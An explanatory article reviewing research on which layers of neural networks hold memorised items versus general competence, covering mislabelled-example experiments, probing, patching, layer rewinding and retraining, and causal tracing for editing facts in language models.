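# Where neural networks keep specific and general knowledge, and what that means for targeted edits

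## What it means for knowledge to be specific, general, or stored in a layer

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. The weights sit in layers that run one after another from input to output. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Training stores both general competence and specific knowledge in the weights. General competence, such as grammar or the ability to draw an inference from a given text, carries over to inputs that were not in the training data. Specific knowledge, such as a stranger's phone number or a page of a novel, is what a network can produce only because a particular item was in the training data.

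The depth hypothesis holds that the early layers, those nearest the input, carry general competence and that the late layers hold specific items. It comes from experiments on image classifiers trained on pictures that included some with wrong labels. It is also called "generalisation first, memorisation second", where memorisation means storing specific knowledge in the weights. If it is right, somebody who wants to remove a private detail, a copyrighted passage or a false fact from a trained network could change a few late layers and leave grammar and reasoning alone. Otherwise, the same edit may miss the item, or affect a lot else along with it. There is demand for such edits because word-for-word memorisation in language models raises concerns that include privacy and copyright (*Reason to Rote*, 2025).

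The experiments so far point in several directions at once. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, collected the earlier findings: late layers for mislabelled images, mostly early layers for passages memorised word for word, and for facts the early, middle or final layers, depending on whose study one reads. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes something close to the reverse of the depth hypothesis, with facts in the early-to-middle layers of language models and multi-step reasoning in the upper ones, though only as a hypothesis to test. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between networks. A good deal of it comes from loose words, because "knowledge" and "stored" each cover several different things. (Neuroscientists have a similar tangle over consolidation, the slow reorganisation of a new memory between hippocampus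 and cortex.)

### How a transformer works

Most of the evidence concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a residual stream that every layer reads from and adds its result to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds persists until a later layer subtracts it, so information in the stream at layer 40 may have come entirely from layer 5.

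Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of their transformed vectors to the stream. In "The capital of France is", attention is how anything about "France" reaches the final "is", where the next token is due. The MLP layer, or feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output, in slightly different symbols, as

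$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{u} g(x\cdot k_u)\,v_u$$

Here $x$ is the stream, and each neuron $u$ has a key vector $k_u$ and a value vector $v_u$. The function $g$ is nonlinear; a common simple version leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. When the stream matches a neuron's key, the neuron adds its value in proportion to the match, which is why people often describe MLP layers as a store of key-value associations. A single neuron could store a fact by having a key that matches "Paris" and a value that raises the score of "France", but the formula equally allows the fact to be spread across hundreds of neurons in a dozen layers.

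After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training compares these with real text. The loss for one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient is the rate at which the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes with each weight $w$, and training moves every weight a small step $\eta$ against it,

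$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

over and over, for billions or trillions of tokens. So one sentence about Paris can nudge weights in all the layers at once. Nothing in the procedure sets the late layers aside for facts. If depth does sort knowledge, training brings that about unasked, and only experiments can show it.

### A wrong label, a passage and a fact

Researchers study three kinds of specific knowledge, and the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" can serve as an example of each.

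Suppose a researcher trains a network to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and deliberately labels one grammatical sentence "ungrammatical". The general rules of English grammar give the opposite label, so a network that still returns "ungrammatical" for that sentence has memorised the example. Experimenters like this pure form of rote memorisation because they know exactly what the network had to memorise and can create as many examples as they want. Dankers and Titov, for instance, flipped 15% of the labels in each of 12 tasks. But flipped labels are artificial, and Dankers and Titov concede that they may not behave like naturally odd cases, such as a sarcastic film review, and are even less likely to behave like facts.

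The same sentence can also be part of a particular document. *FictionalQA* (2025) tests for verbatim memorisation in the standard way, by splitting a stretch of training text in two, feeding the network the first part, and checking whether it produces the second part exactly. Six very common words would prove nothing, since any decent language model can complete them, so experimenters use longer runs, such as 50 tokens. *Reason to Rote* cites earlier work in which even verbatim memorisation drew on the model's general command of language.

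A fact has features of both specific and general knowledge. *FictionalQA* counts a fact as memorised when the model reproduces its content in quite different words, and notes that models very often learn facts without memorising verbatim any document that contains them. The capital of France has to be learned by rote, since skill in English isn't enough to work out that it is Paris and not Lyon. But knowing it also resembles general competence, because the model can use the fact to answer questions in any wording and make further inferences, and no single training example is its source. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, places factual question answering nearest the memorising end, with an effect that grows with model size, and translation and reasoning nearer the generalising end. Facts are awkward to delete because it is unclear where they end. A flipped label has one output to change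 and a passage has one string, but anyone editing a model so that Paris is no longer the capital of France must also decide whether the Eiffel Tower should still be in the French capital.

### Four meanings of "stored in layer L"

The claim that layer L stores a fact can mean four things. The fact may be *readable* there, meaning that a probe, a small classifier trained on the layer's activations (the numbers in the stream at that depth), can recover it. Layer L may *carry* the fact in a forward pass, an ordinary run from input to output. Patching tests this by replacing what the layer adds in one run with what it added in a run on a different input, then checking whether the answer changes to match. The fact may *need* layer L, so that damaging the layer destroys the fact. Or the fact may be *changeable* there by a weight edit, a deliberate change to some weights after training.

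A network small enough to work out by hand shows how these can differ. It has three layers, takes in one of four cities and returns a country. Its stream holds four numbers, $u$, $v$, $s$ and $a$. The first two encode the city: Paris is (1, 1), Lyon (−1, −1), Rome (1, −1) and Milan (−1, 1). The other two start at zero. The network returns France if $a$ is positive at the end and Italy if it is negative. The product $uv$ therefore gives the right answer, since it is +1 for the French cities and −1 for the Italian ones.

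- Layer 1 adds $uv$ to $s$. No later layer uses $s$.
- Layer 2 adds $uv$ to $a$.
- Layer 3 adds $uv(1-|a|)$ to $a$, which is nothing if $a$ is already 1 or −1, and the whole answer if $a$ is 0.

No linear probe can separate the French cities from the Italian ones at the input, because no straight line puts Paris and Lyon on one side and Rome and Milan on the other. After layer 1, a probe can separate them perfectly using $s$, so by that test the fact is in layer 1. But if we run the network on Paris and patch in what layer 1 adds for Rome, $s$ becomes −1 and the output is still France. The same swap at layer 2 makes $a$ equal to −1, layer 3 adds nothing, and the output is Italy, so by this test the fact is in layer 2. If we instead delete layer 2's contribution, $a$ stays at 0, layer 3 adds the missing +1, and the output is France again. Deleting only layer 1 or only layer 3 also leaves the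 output correct, so no single layer is necessary for the fact.

An edit can work in any layer. Adding one neuron to layer 3 that responds only to (1, 1) and adds −2 to $a$ moves Paris to Italy and leaves Lyon in France. The same neuron also works in layer 2. In layer 1, a neuron that flips $v$ for Paris works too, but it makes the layers above process Paris as if it were Rome.

Large models show the same splits. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B Instruct, an 80-layer model, on 28 synthetic conversations about planning research to find where it represents the other speaker's expertise. A probe choosing among four levels of expertise did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. Patching in the difference at layer 8 had almost no effect on the final layer, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is full transmission. The effect was 0.86 at layer 36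 and passed 0.90 at layer 40, by which point the probe had fallen to near chance. The study used one model and a tiny corpus, and a speaker's expertise is not a fact about the world. But *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gap in a small transformer that matches brackets, where probes could read three variables but the network used only one. A probe result on its own therefore looks like weak evidence of storage.

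Patching is better because it shows influence, but it is also inconclusive. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) points out that an activation that changes the answer may contain the answer or may only guide later layers towards it.

Tests that disable part of a network are hard to interpret because other parts can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when experimenters disabled a layer in a 32-layer model, later layers made up for part of the loss. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched two models, of 32 and 36 layers, for a minimal set of layers that must process a name before the model produces the right fact. For about 80% of the facts, they found a second set that also worked, usually deeper and longer. They say it is unclear whether the models ever use these alternative sets in normal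 operation.

The formula for the toy network's layer 3 never changes, but the layer's contribution grows as $a$ shrinks, so it can look like a spare that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in real models is similarly fixed in advance. In four models that judged statements true or false, they gradually reduced the signal in one or two key neurons instead of deleting it. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the key neurons less as the signal weakened. Whether compensation is fixed in advance or switches on after damage, a damage test can make a component look less important than it is.

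A harsher kind of damage replaces the weights themselves, which Dankers and Titov did in two ways. In layer swapping, they trained one copy of a network with some wrong labels and another with the right ones, then moved layers from the second into the first. In layer retraining, they reset the chosen layers to their state before the task, froze the others, and retrained on correctly labelled examples only. If the network still gives the wrong labels afterwards, those labels did not depend on the replaced layers. Losing the labels is weaker evidence that they did, because retraining can settle on any of several solutions, some of which would have kept the labels. In a control experiment that confined the wrong labels to two known layers, swapping and retraining identified a correct layer almost every time, though the set-up happened to suit them. Probing and a comparison of gradients did so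 only a little over 60% of the time.

Changeability is the loosest of the four. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) rewrote facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, by editing one layer at a time. On average, the edits achieved more than 96% of the greatest possible effect at every layer they tried except the last. When an edit works at nearly any layer, its success at one of them is very weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

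### What an edit is scored on, and what it can leave behind

Hase and colleagues grade an edit on three things. Suppose an editor wants "Paris is located in" to continue with "Italy". Write $p$ for the probability of "Italy" before the edit and $p'$ for the probability after. The rewrite score is the gain as a share of the room available,

$$\frac{p'-p}{1-p}$$

so a rise from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to other wordings, such as "Paris is situated in", and averages them. The neighbourhood score checks that similar facts have stayed put. For "Marseille is located in" it is

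$$1-\frac{|p'-p|}{0.5+|p-0.5|}$$

where the denominator is the largest change possible. If "Italy" creeps up from 0.02 to 0.30 for Marseille, the score falls to about 0.71. The three pull against each other in a useful way. An edit that moves every city to Italy does splendidly on the first two and terribly on the third, and one that catches only the exact prompt passes the first and third but fails on paraphrases.

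All three scores measure only outputs, so they don't show whether the old fact is still in the network. The layer-3 edit in the toy network would get full marks because the network now puts Paris in Italy and its answer for Lyon is unchanged. But layer 2 still adds +1 for France, a probe can still read France from $s$, and deleting the one new neuron restores the old answer. The edit is therefore suppression, which stops the knowledge from being expressed. To count as removal, it would have to leave nothing in the weights from which anyone could recover the knowledge.

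Suppression may be enough for a false fact, but not for a phone number, at least once other people can get the weights. They can then probe the inner layers or retrain the network a little to try to recover the number. Dankers and Titov make a similar distinction. They note that a local edit does not necessarily erase what the network memorised, which may be harmless for facts about cities but is more worrying for personal information. They suggest this may also be why people can so easily undo safety measures in language models. Removal is also hard to demonstrate, because a failed attempt at recovery rules out only the method used. The clean comparison would be with a network trained from scratch without the item, but for a large language model that would cost about as much as training the original.

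## Mislabelled training examples in image and text classifiers

The experiments behind the depth hypothesis go back to 2016, when Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image classifiers can learn a training set almost perfectly even when its labels have been randomly shuffled. Such networks could memorise everything, but on normal data they mostly learn features that carry over to new pictures. Researchers therefore wanted to know when memorisation happens during training, and in which layers. By 2021 the usual answer was that it happens late in training and in the last few layers. Another group contradicted the part about layers in 2023. Dankers and Titov tested text classifiers in 2024 and mostly agreed with that group, though their results partly support the earlier answer.

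### Why a random label has to be memorised

Suppose an experimenter chooses the label for a picture of a cat by lottery, and the lottery gives "truck". Nothing in the picture points to that answer, so a network that returns it must have memorised the example. Vitaly Feldman turned the idea into a definition, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, rate as an effective way to tell rote learning from the learning of patterns. The memorisation of a picture $x$ with label $y$ is

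$$\Pr[f(x)=y \mid \text{trained with } (x,y)]-\Pr[f(x)=y \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer. For the cat labelled "truck", the first probability is close to 1 and the second close to 0. For a typical cat labelled "cat" both are close to 1, so the difference is about zero. Computing this score for real data means training a great many networks with and without each example. Wrong labels are a cheap way to get examples that are sure to score high.

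When labels are randomised, the draw should be able to produce the correct label too, as Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose there are three classes, a, b and c, and the experimenter draws only wrong labels. An example randomly labelled "a" must then belong to b or c, so features typical of b and c help to predict its label, and the network doesn't have to rely on memorisation alone. Stephenson and colleagues therefore let some of their random labels be correct by chance. Dankers and Titov drew only wrong labels, and seven of their 12 tasks have just two classes, so in those the wrong label is always the other class. This probably helps the network only a little at their noise rate of 15%, because most examples with the features of a class still carry its correct label.

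Networks usually learn random labels late. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports this pattern in multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without convolution or attention. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the networks still gave the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples when 20% of the labels were random, and for 83% when 80% were. They had memorised at most 3% of the mislabelled examples. Memorisation started around epochs 10 to 12, after accuracy on new examples had peaked.

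Stephenson and colleagues explain the delay with the gradient. For the weight in the last layer that connects feature $\beta$ to class $\alpha$ it is, slightly simplified,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{\alpha\beta}}=\Big\langle \big(p_\alpha(x)-y_\alpha(x)\big)\big(\phi_\beta(x)-\bar\phi_\beta\big)\Big\rangle$$

Here $p_\alpha(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $\alpha$, $y_\alpha(x)$ is 1 if the training label is $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, $\phi_\beta(x)$ is the strength of feature $\beta$ in picture $x$, $\bar\phi_\beta$ is its average over the training set, and the angle brackets average over all training examples. At the start of training the network gives every class about the same probability, so the $p$ term averages to about zero. The remaining term depends on how far the examples labelled $\alpha$ differ, on average, from all the others. Correctly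 labelled cats have whiskers and ears in common, so their contributions add up. Pictures labelled "cat" at random are a random sample of the training set, so their average differs from the overall average only by sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of their number.

CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, has 500 training pictures per class. If half the labels are shuffled, about 250 of the pictures with any given label are random. A feature's average over those 250 pictures typically differs from its average over the whole dataset by about $1/\sqrt{250}$, or 6%, of the feature's standard deviation. A feature that real members of the class share might be a whole standard deviation above average. So at first the correct labels contribute much more to the gradient than the wrong ones. As the network fits the correct labels, their errors shrink, and the wrong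 labels, which still have large errors, account for more of the remaining gradient.

This order isn't universal. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113 with some wrong answers mixed in, and the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. One possible reason is that in modular addition every first number goes with every answer equally often, so correct examples share no simple feature that would help the network learn them sooner. But Liu and Lu saw the same reversal in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, which do share features within a class. They attribute the reversal to full-batch training, where every step uses the whole training set, because a noisy label can then send a larger signal per example than a clean one. Stephenson and colleagues, by contrast,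 used batches of 1,024.

### Where the wrong label becomes visible

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how many layers a trained network needs to reach its final answer. At each of a series of layers, they found the 30 training pictures whose activations were most similar to those of a given picture, and took the most common class among the 30 as that layer's prediction. The *prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which all the predictions match the network's final answer. If the predictions at layers 1 to 7 are cat, cat, dog, cat, truck, truck, truck and the final answer is truck, the prediction depth is 5.

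Typical members of a class had low prediction depths. Some had a depth of zero, meaning that a vote among the raw pictures already gave the right class. The pictures that settled only at the end were mislabelled or visually confusing. Baldock and colleagues then randomised 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with ten classes, and used it to train VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. In the early layers, the mislabelled pictures got votes for their true class, and in later layers the votes shifted to the assigned label. The same shift happens during training, as in the perceptrons. Across four datasets, the examples with low prediction depth were also, on average, the ones the network learned first.

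A correct label can have the same effect as a wrong one when a picture resembles another class. For example, ResNet-18, an 18-layer network of a common type, tends to confuse photographs of birds in flight against a blue sky with aeroplanes. When Baldock and colleagues left such a picture out of the training data, the network settled on the wrong class in an early layer. When they included it with its correct label, "bird", the prediction depth was high.

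Baldock and colleagues concluded that the picture of early layers generalising and late layers memorising fits what was known about the order of learning. They expected the same in other kinds of task, but left that for later work. However, prediction depth is biased towards late layers for mislabelled examples, because it marks only the end of the process by which the network fits the wrong label. A cat labelled "truck" starts out surrounded by cats, so a vote among its 30 neighbours will go against "truck" until the network has moved it most of the way to the trucks. Layer 2 could add a small mark that identifies this picture, and layers 3 to 10 could amplify it, but the result of the vote would not change until about layer 10.

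Stephenson and colleagues used a different measure, *manifold capacity*, on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-100 with half the labels permuted. The network was trained until it had memorised the permuted labels. At any layer, the activations for the pictures of one class form a cloud. Manifold capacity is the largest number of classes per dimension, $P/N$, for which a flat boundary can separate the clouds in most random splits of the classes into two groups. Small, tight clouds give a high capacity. Capacity is at its floor when the points in each cloud have nothing in common. A flat boundary in $N$ dimensions can separate about $2N$ unrelated points, so the limit for $P$ clouds of $M$ such points is $PM=2N$, which gives $P/N=2/M$. They used 50 pictures per class, so the floor was 0.04.

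Stephenson and colleagues sorted the mislabelled pictures both by assigned label and by true class, and computed the capacity for each. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, capacity for the true classes rose with depth, just as it did for new pictures, even though training had been pushing the mislabelled pictures towards other labels. Capacity for the assigned labels stayed at its minimum in every layer. By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed, but from layer 16 of 21 (counting pooling layers) onwards, capacity for the assigned labels rose sharply and capacity for the true classes fell. The late layers had broken up the groups formed by the early layers and regrouped the pictures by their random labels. The abruptness of this shift surprised the researchers, since earlier work had led them to expect a gradual change with depth.

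This is still evidence about what can be read from each layer. Both groups found that the wrong labels become visible in the late layers, and I know of no newer result that overturns this for ordinary image classifiers.

### Rewinding and retraining layers

To test whether the late layers are also responsible for memorising the wrong labels, Stephenson and colleagues took VGG-16 after 1,000 epochs, when it had fully memorised them, and reset the weights of only one layer to their values at an earlier epoch. This is called *layer rewinding*. Rewinding the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of the best that early stopping could achieve, even though the three layers above it kept their final weights. Rewinding an early layer had no such effect. In AlexNet, a smaller network, rewinding the last layer recovered much of the lost test accuracy, and in ResNet-18 rewinding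 either of the last two layers had an effect.

The score measures accuracy on new pictures, so it shows that the network still had its general competence and that one late layer was interfering with it. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to edit late layers, but it doesn't show whether the information behind the wrong labels was gone. If lower layers had marked individual pictures and the last convolutional layer had turned those marks into labels, rewinding that layer would have the same effect on test accuracy but leave the marks in place, which would be suppression in the terms used earlier.

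In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues gave 10% of the training pictures an incorrect label and trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer for 50 epochs, on CIFAR-10 and on two sets of pictures of digits. They then rewound one layer at a time (or one block of layers, in the two larger networks) to its weights from earlier in training, and counted how many of the wrong labels the network still gave. Rewinding the final layers made little difference. The networks had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels by epoch 30, but rewinding a single layer to a point before then generally left the wrong labels in place. The layers that did matter varied. In ResNet-50, the third block mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on handwritten digits. The layers that mattered also tended to be the ones the network needed for correctly labelled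 pictures.

Layer retraining, which Dankers and Titov later adopted, is a stricter test. Maini and colleagues reset one layer of ResNet-9 to its random starting values and retrained it alone, for up to 20 epochs, on the correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, although the new layer had never seen those pictures. For example, when the last layer is reset, the frozen layers below it still place a cat mislabelled as a truck among the real trucks. The new last layer learns from the real trucks to label that region "truck", so it labels the cat a truck too.

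A layer counts as redundant if the network gives the wrong labels again after that layer is retrained. On handwritten digits, the network gave over 70% of the wrong labels partway through the retraining of layer 5, then fewer than 10%. Maini and colleagues still count that layer as redundant, because a solution with the wrong labels evidently existed. This reading is fair, but it means the test can only show that layers are unimportant. Elsewhere they do say that layers 4 and 5 were important for mislabelled examples, whereas no single layer was important for rare but correctly labelled pictures.

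Their third piece of evidence is weaker. They compared the gradient from the mislabelled pictures with the gradient from the rest in every layer, and no layer stood out. The mislabelled 10% contributed about as much as the other 90%, in the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues take this to mean that wrong labels influence all the layers and work against the right ones. But they also report that the total gradient was much smaller than either part. Two vectors that nearly cancel must have about the same length and point in opposite directions, however many examples produced each one and wherever the memorising happens. Gradient comparisons also did badly when Dankers and Titov tried them on networks where they knew which layers held the wrong labels.

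Maini and colleagues then moved from layers to individual neurons. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, they found the neuron in ResNet-9 that mattered most to the answer, set it to zero, and repeated this until the answer changed. In convolutional layers, they counted a whole channel, the output of one filter across the entire picture, as a neuron. The search favoured neurons whose removal would have little effect on the answers for other pictures. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones, and the removed neurons were spread across the layers in much the same way for both groups. They took this as a sign that a handful of neurons, spread over the network, holds each memorised example.

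Five may be an underestimate of how many channels store information about a mislabelled picture. A cat labelled "truck" still has all the features of a cat, which favour the answer "cat", so the wrong label probably wins by a small margin. Baldock and colleagues found that margins shrink as prediction depth grows, with a correlation of about −0.7, although they measured this on test pictures. Removing five channels may be enough to change the answer while leaving most of what the network stored about the picture in place. The count is still useful as a measure of how many channels the wrong answer needs.

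### Twelve text tasks

Maini and colleagues replaced one layer or block at a time, so their test could miss wrong labels stored redundantly across a few neighbouring layers. Dankers and Titov tested for this by swapping and retraining runs of consecutive layers, from one layer up to all 12. They took four models already trained on large amounts of text (BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, in versions with roughly 100 to 160 million weights) and trained them further on one task at a time, with some labels flipped. The tasks ranged from judging whether one sentence follows from another to sorting news stories by topic.

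For most combinations of model and task, replacing even the most effective single layer made the model drop fewer than 15% of the wrong labels. Undoing the memorisation completely required replacing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers in the two tasks the paper describes in detail, and the other tasks looked similar. Where layers differed in importance, the early ones usually mattered more, which is the opposite of what the depth hypothesis predicts. In a 24-layer version of OPT, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

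To see why early replacements worked better, Dankers and Titov followed the mislabelled examples through the layers. For an example whose true class is $b$ and whose assigned class is $a$, they took the average activations of each class, $c_a$ and $c_b$, and worked out how far along the line between the two averages the example lies. With $h$ for its activations, the position is

$$t=\frac{(h-c_a)\cdot(c_b-c_a)}{\lVert c_b-c_a\rVert^2}$$

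which is 1 at the average of the true class and 0 at that of the assigned one. The mislabelled examples drifted from the true side to the assigned side a little in each layer, starting near the bottom. There was no layer at which they jumped. Replacing the bottom six layers with layers from a correctly trained copy stopped the drift in every task. Replacing the top six did so in only a few, presumably because by then the examples had already moved too far.

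Dankers and Titov found that the layer at which the average mislabelled example crosses the midpoint, $t=0.5$, varied systematically between tasks. The crossing came early in sentence-inference tasks, which are hard for these small models, and late in topic classification, which is easy for them. Across all models and tasks, the depth of the crossing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the model generalised, and within single models the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. They measured generalisation by training on random halves of the data and checking how often the model favoured an example's label when that example was in the half left out of training. Most of the late-crossing tasks have more than two classes, which could have produced the pattern by itself, so Dankers and Titov also reran some of the analyses with two-class versions.

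The layers where a classifier memorises mislabelled examples may depend on how early in the network it can do the task. A model that can recognise a sports story by layer 3 plausibly groups a mislabelled one with the other sports stories first, and the later layers then have to override that grouping. If the model has no good general rule until layer 10, or never finds one, there is nothing to override, and the early layers may start separating out individual examples. Late memorisation would then be a by-product of the model's ability to do that particular task in its early layers, and the layer to edit would vary with the task.

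### Why the studies disagree

Stephenson and colleagues permuted half of the labels and Baldock and colleagues randomised 40%, while the two studies that found memorisation spread out used 5 to 20%. This difference in noise rate doesn't explain the late geometry, because Stephenson and colleagues also measured manifold capacity in three networks with anything from none to all of the labels permuted, and the wrong labels were undetectable in the early and middle layers at every rate. The noise rate might still affect the rewinding results, where the two groups' rates don't overlap. Having half the labels wrong greatly lowers test accuracy, so a rewound layer has a lot of accuracy to restore.

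Regularisation, meaning anything in training that discourages rote learning, has a clearer effect. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every label random. To test the learned features, they classified each image by a vote of its nearest neighbours, using the true labels. Without data augmentation, the accuracy of this vote at the end of the main network fell from about 40% before training to 12%, close to guessing, while the earliest layers lost only a few points. With augmentation, which crops, flips, recolours and blends the images afresh at every step, accuracy reached 76%, against 91% for a network trained on correct labels with the same augmentation. When the random-label network was trained with augmentation, only a small block of layers at the very end fitted the random labels.

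Anagnostidis and colleagues think the cause is limited capacity. Augmentation produces too many variants of each picture for the network to memorise one by one, so it has to learn what the variants have in common before it can attach a label to them. Those common features also help it recognise objects. This suggests that training can push the memorisation of wrong labels into the last layers. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to reduce that memorisation overall, using a regulariser that lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on mislabelled training pictures while its accuracy on the correctly labelled ones stayed high.

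However, regularisation does not fully explain the dispute. Stephenson and colleagues say they used none, yet they still found memorisation in the late layers. Their specification of VGG-16 does list dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, in two of the last three layers. But their AlexNet had no dropout, and its wrong labels also became visible only in the last layers, though the effect was weaker.

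Architecture also matters, but it doesn't separate the two groups of studies, since ResNets appear in both. Maini and colleagues found different critical layers in different networks, and even in the same network on different pictures. Stephenson and colleagues also trained a small network of five ordinary layers on artificial data, where the wrong labels began to show after layer 2. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) reports that in image networks trained without labels, memorisation per layer tends to rise with depth, but units that memorise heavily occur throughout the network, including in the first layers.

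Most of the disagreement seems to arise because the evidence for late layers largely concerns what can be read from a layer, while the evidence against them concerns what the network's output depends on. Dankers and Titov applied both kinds of test to the same models with the same flipped labels, so differences in noise, regularisation or architecture can't explain why probes pointed to deeper layers than swapping and retraining did. Probes were the less accurate method in their control experiment, but a gradual drift across layers would also produce this split, because the outcome would depend on its start in early layers and a probe could detect its end in later ones.

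Rewinding the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 was a real intervention, so its result needs a separate explanation. The difference may lie in what was measured: Stephenson and colleagues measured accuracy on new pictures, while Maini and colleagues measured accuracy on the wrong labels. Stephenson and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the training set, where half the labels were permuted. By that measure, the early layers' weights took longer to settle than the late layers', so the network's accuracy on its training labels, including the wrong ones, depended on recent changes to the early layers. This fits rather well with what Maini and colleagues found two years later.

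A network's hidden layers can still reveal an image's true class when its output is wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained several image classifiers on corrupted labels and then built a simple probe for each layer, using the same corrupted labels. The probe finds the directions in which each class's training activations vary most, and assigns a new image to the class whose directions are at the smallest angle to the image's activations. For handwritten digits with about 72% of the labels changed, the network classified 34% of new digits correctly, while the probe on its later layers got over 80% right. Even the raw images of digits separate fairly well, but the probe often did better on hidden layers than on the input. So the late layers of these networks can hold information about both the true class and the wrong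 label.

Liu and Lu separated the rule from the memorised wrong answers in networks trained on modular addition. A network that has learned the rule stores it as waves, with each neuron's weights rising and falling at a regular frequency as the input number increases. Liu and Lu split each neuron's weights into the strongest frequency and the remainder. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the strongest frequencies alone solved new sums almost perfectly, while the remainder still reproduced many of the wrong answers. Sorting whole neurons into a generalising group and a memorising group helped much less, because the rule and the exceptions share the same neurons. Deleting neurons to remove the wrong answers would therefore also remove some of the network's ability to add.

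## Single facts: causal tracing, editing and weight grafting

A classifier that memorises a wrong label has to override a general rule, which may be why the label becomes readable only in late layers. Facts need not follow the same pattern, because no general rule gives, for example, the location of the Space Needle. In the best-known experiments, from 2022, researchers located facts in the early and middle layers of language models and used that result to edit individual facts. The edits worked, but a year later Hase and colleagues showed that editing works about equally well in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. More recent work suggests that a model can retrieve the same fact by two routes, one of which runs through the late layers.

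### Tracing a fact through the network

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which finds activations that can restore a correct answer after noise has destroyed it. Hase and colleagues give an example from GPT-J, the 28-layer model they edited, with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The method runs the model on this prompt in three ways.

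1. In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter saves the activations at every token and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The prompt still asks for a city, but the model has lost most of the information about which landmark it concerns. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
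3. In the restored run, the input is as noisy as before, but at one token and one layer the experimenter puts back the saved activation. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation brought the probability back to 0.46, it would reverse half the drop caused by the corruption. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows where a clean activation helps most.

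Meng and colleagues made such maps for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers numbered from 0 to 47, completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the final token's activations in the last layers brought the answer back, as expected, because the model computes its prediction there. More surprisingly, restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name, the "le" of "Needle", recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

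These are averages, and some names behave differently. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the activations that mattered were at "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". Restoring ten layers at once also makes it harder to tell which layers matter. Hase and colleagues point out that a result plotted at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while a result plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, which gives layer 5 an advantage. When they restored fewer layers at a time, the peaks for individual facts moved towards the first and last layers.

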